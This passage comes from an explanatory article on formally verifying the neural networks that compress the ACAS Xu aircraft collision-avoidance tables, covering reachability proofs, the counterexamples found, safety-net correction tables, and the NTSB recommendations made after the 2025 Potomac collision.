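| If the vertical separation is large and the last output was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

In disproving the false property, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. But the search took more than four days of computing for the property in the top row alone. Reluplex also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could limit rounding errors but not rule out their effect on the results.

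### Why a correct turn may not be enough

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". Each property concerns a single output for a given input, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of outputs and on how the aircraft move after each one.

A network could have the property that Katz and colleagues proved for an intruder directly ahead and still cause a collision. For example, it could always command a turn when an intruder is ahead, but turn towards it, going right if the intruder is slightly to the right and left if it is slightly to the left. After a right turn, the intruder appears on the left, so the network commands a left turn next, and the aircraft swings from side to side until it hits the intruder.

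A closed-loop proof has to include the aircraft's movement. Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified public systems, one for climbs and descents and one for turns, and compressed both into neural networks. They divided all possible situations into small cells and calculated every command the networks could give in each cell. From those commands they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and they repeated this step until no new cells appeared. If no reachable cell contains a near mid-air collision, the system is safe as long as the assumptions hold.

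Both systems were proved safe when the aircraft's movements were tightly limited. The vertical system, tested against intruders in level flight, remained provably safe when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. But with a pilot delay of three seconds, near mid-air collisions became reachable, because the network kept reversing its command before the pilot had carried out the last one. Forbidding a second reversal removed these collisions. For the turning system, the proof failed when position errors reached 5 per cent of the distance, and also when both aircraft flew at the same speed. A failed proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous, because the method deliberately overestimates where the aircraft could go.

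*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, by Bak and Tran (2022), removes that doubt for the 45 networks. Bak and Tran made the networks' task as easy as possible, with perfect sensors, pilots who obeyed instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, one second at a time, to find situations that led to them. To keep the number of situations manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and directions to a grid, then replayed each suspected failure on the original networks without rounding.

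The search usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks commanded a turn back into it. In another, the command switched from a weak left to a strong right a few seconds before the near mid-air collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

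Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft using the avoidance system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, they could prove the rounded system safe. They tested only the networks, not the table, so their results don't show how many of the failures came from compressing the table into networks.

Ordinary simulation could easily have missed these cases. In 1.5 million random encounters at a constant altitude difference of zero, an average of 17 ended in a near mid-air collision. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained none. A low risk ratio doesn't rule out such cases either, because it compares total numbers of near mid-air collisions, and a system can prevent many while causing a few new ones.

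Checks of single outputs can still support a full proof if they cover the right properties. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from control rules already proved safe for unlimited time, derive a condition on the network's outputs, and check the network against it. If the network passes, the safety proof also applies to it. For networks that command climbs and descents, the method proved safety in some scenarios, and in others it listed the regions where the network failed.

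### Safety nets

Another approach is to let the network make errors and store the corrections. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues develop this approach, which others proposed in 2021, in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (August 2026). They train a network to reproduce a table and compare the two at every point. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the correct command in a small extra table. In flight, the computer checks the extra table first and uses the network only if there is no entry.

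They applied this to Julian and Kochenderfer's two simplified systems:

| System | Points where the network was right | Size of networks | Size of extra table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The remaining 2.23 per cent for climbs and descents amounts to about 800,000 points, so the corrections take up far more space than the networks. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB. A better network needs fewer corrections, but even a poor one gives the right command at every point once the corrections are in place.

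Here "right" means the command matches the original table. If the table contains a bad command, like the "do not climb" that Jeannin and colleagues found, the safety net reproduces it. The guarantee also applies only at the listed points. Between them, the program rounds to the nearest one, and nobody has proved that the resulting flight paths are safe. Christensen and colleagues add that the full ACAS X tables would be much larger, so these sizes are not estimates for a certified system.

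A safety net therefore solves the problem of compressing a table and makes the network as verifiable as the table it replaces. Coverage still depends on the table, the model used to compute it, and the conditions under which the aircraft announces a command.

### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, an airliner approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter about 300 feet above the Potomac River. All 67 people on board the two aircraft died.

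TCAS II gives no climb or descend commands below about 1,000 feet above the ground. On the last part of an approach it can at most announce "traffic, traffic", and the crew must find the other aircraft by eye. Suppressing commands this low makes sense because an aircraft that descends to avoid another may hit the ground, and a crew about to land has little time to judge a false alarm. False alarms are also common near airports. In the US data that Kochenderfer and colleagues present, 15 per cent of commands occurred in airport traffic patterns and another 12 per cent on approaches to parallel runways, and most commands came during normal, safe flight.

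The height limit creates a blind spot that improving tau can't remove. Even if the program calculates the danger there correctly, it stays silent, as it would in a harmless encounter. People set the limit deliberately and decided where helicopters may fly, so the gap didn't come from an agent exploiting the score.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, placed the cause mainly outside the aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. Its letter to the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists the design of the helicopter routes around the airport as the first safety issue, followed by heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight, unclear guidance on the routes' altitudes, and gaps in both aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment (NTSB, 2026). Only eight of the letter's 33 recommendations concern such equipment, and another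 is for routes that keep helicopters vertically separated from approach paths.

Two of the eight recommendations deal with the height limits. In A-26-34, the NTSB asks the FAA to evaluate whether ACAS Xa could give both traffic warnings and commands at lower altitudes than it does now. If the evaluation finds this safe, the NTSB asks the FAA in A-26-35 to require the change on all aircraft that must carry a collision-avoidance system. The NTSB separately recommends requiring ACAS X on those aircraft, whether new or already in service.

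The recommendations leave open whether lower limits would be safe. Evaluating them would require a realistic model of aircraft on approach, which the 2012 version of ACAS X lacked for parallel runways. Without one, lower limits could add false alarms just before landing.
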